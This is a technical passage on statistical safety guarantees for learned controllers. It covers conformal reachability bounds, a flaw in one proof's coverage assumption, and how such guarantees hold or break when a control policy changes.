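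One method trains an ordinary network to predict the next state, then collects calibration trajectories by running the controller on the real system, or on a simulator in the method's tests. For each trajectory, it weights the prediction error at each step and records the largest weighted error. With 900 trajectories and a target coverage of 90%, the 811th smallest of these errors sets the size of the region around each predicted state. The method then checks whether the regions avoid all unsafe states. A BNN's mean prediction could replace the network's, and a poor posterior would then make the regions larger but would not invalidate the coverage.

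Another version calibrates each step separately and divides the allowed error probability among the steps, which limits how many steps it can cover. With 1,000 calibration trajectories and a total error probability of 0.1, it cannot produce finite regions for more than 100 steps.

Let $\hat x$ be the share of $N$ random starting states that pass the check. Ma and colleagues give the lower bound

$$\left(\hat x - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac2\delta}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$$

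on the probability of a safe run, where $1-\alpha$ is the coverage and $\delta$ allows for sampling error. They use $N=2{,}000$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, so the bound cannot exceed 0.83 even if every starting state passes. To reach 0.95 with $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.01$, all of about 6,100 starting states would have to pass.

The proof has a gap because it assumes 90% coverage from every starting state, while conformal prediction guarantees 90% only on average across them. For example, coverage could be 100% for four fifths of the starting states and 50% for the rest. If a fraction $x$ of starting states pass, average coverage supports only a bound of $x-\alpha$, not $x(1-\alpha)$. The two bounds are equal when every state passes, but for $x=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$ they are 0.40 and 0.45.

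Ma and colleagues trained controllers for high reward and long verified safety in seven environments, including a pole on a cart, drones and a navigation task with 72 dimensions. They compared these controllers with ones trained by five other reinforcement learning methods. On the cart task, their method's controllers kept a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the others had one beyond 20 steps. On some drone tasks, other methods matched its guarantee only because their drones stayed almost still. The method scales to far more dimensions than the puck's certificate, but its guarantees are statistical and cover short runs.

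### What happens when the policy changes?

When a new policy takes the system outside the region the data cover, some guarantees no longer apply, while others stay valid but depend more on the posterior or on assumptions about the plant.

| Method | Effect of a new policy | What the engineer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation-based calibration | Past results may concern the wrong predictions | Repeat it for predictions along the new path |
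| $\hat k$ | Unchanged if the data are the same | Check whether the remaining error affects the new path |
| Held-out trajectories, plant tests | Results no longer apply | Collect new runs |
| Lowest of several certificates | Old values no longer apply, and shared errors may be larger | Certify the new policy under every posterior |
| Envelopes of several networks | Still cover new starting states in the family, but the scores change | Collect new scores and retrain |
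| Credible sets | Still valid if the sets are right at every state | Check that the filter can still find an action |
| Safe weight sets | Still valid for controllers inside the box | Verify any controller outside it |
| PAC-Bayes for controllers | Still valid for a new draw from $Q$, if the noise does not depend on the policy | Compute a new bound if $Q$ changes |
| Conformal reachability | Coverage may fall | Calibrate again on new runs |

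In conformal reachability, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new trajectory distributions. If the old and new policies' next-state distributions are up to 0.05 apart at each step, the trajectory distributions can be up to $1-0.95^{10}=0.40$ apart after ten steps. Coverage could then fall from 90% to 50%. Robust conformal prediction can allow for such a shift, but only if the engineer can bound its size in advance.

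PAC-Bayes control can reuse the same noise sequences for different controllers because the dynamics are known. This fails if the policy affects the disturbances, for example if a drone that flies closer to a wall meets more turbulence.

Collecting new data after every change solves part of the problem. Ma and colleagues gather new trajectories with the current policy in each round of training and use separate ones for the final calibration. The separation matters because choosing among many policies with the same test runs favours those that pass by luck. If 20 policies each have a true success probability of 0.95, the chance that at least one completes 59 runs without a failure is 63%. To keep the overall error at 5%, each policy would need 117 runs without a failure.
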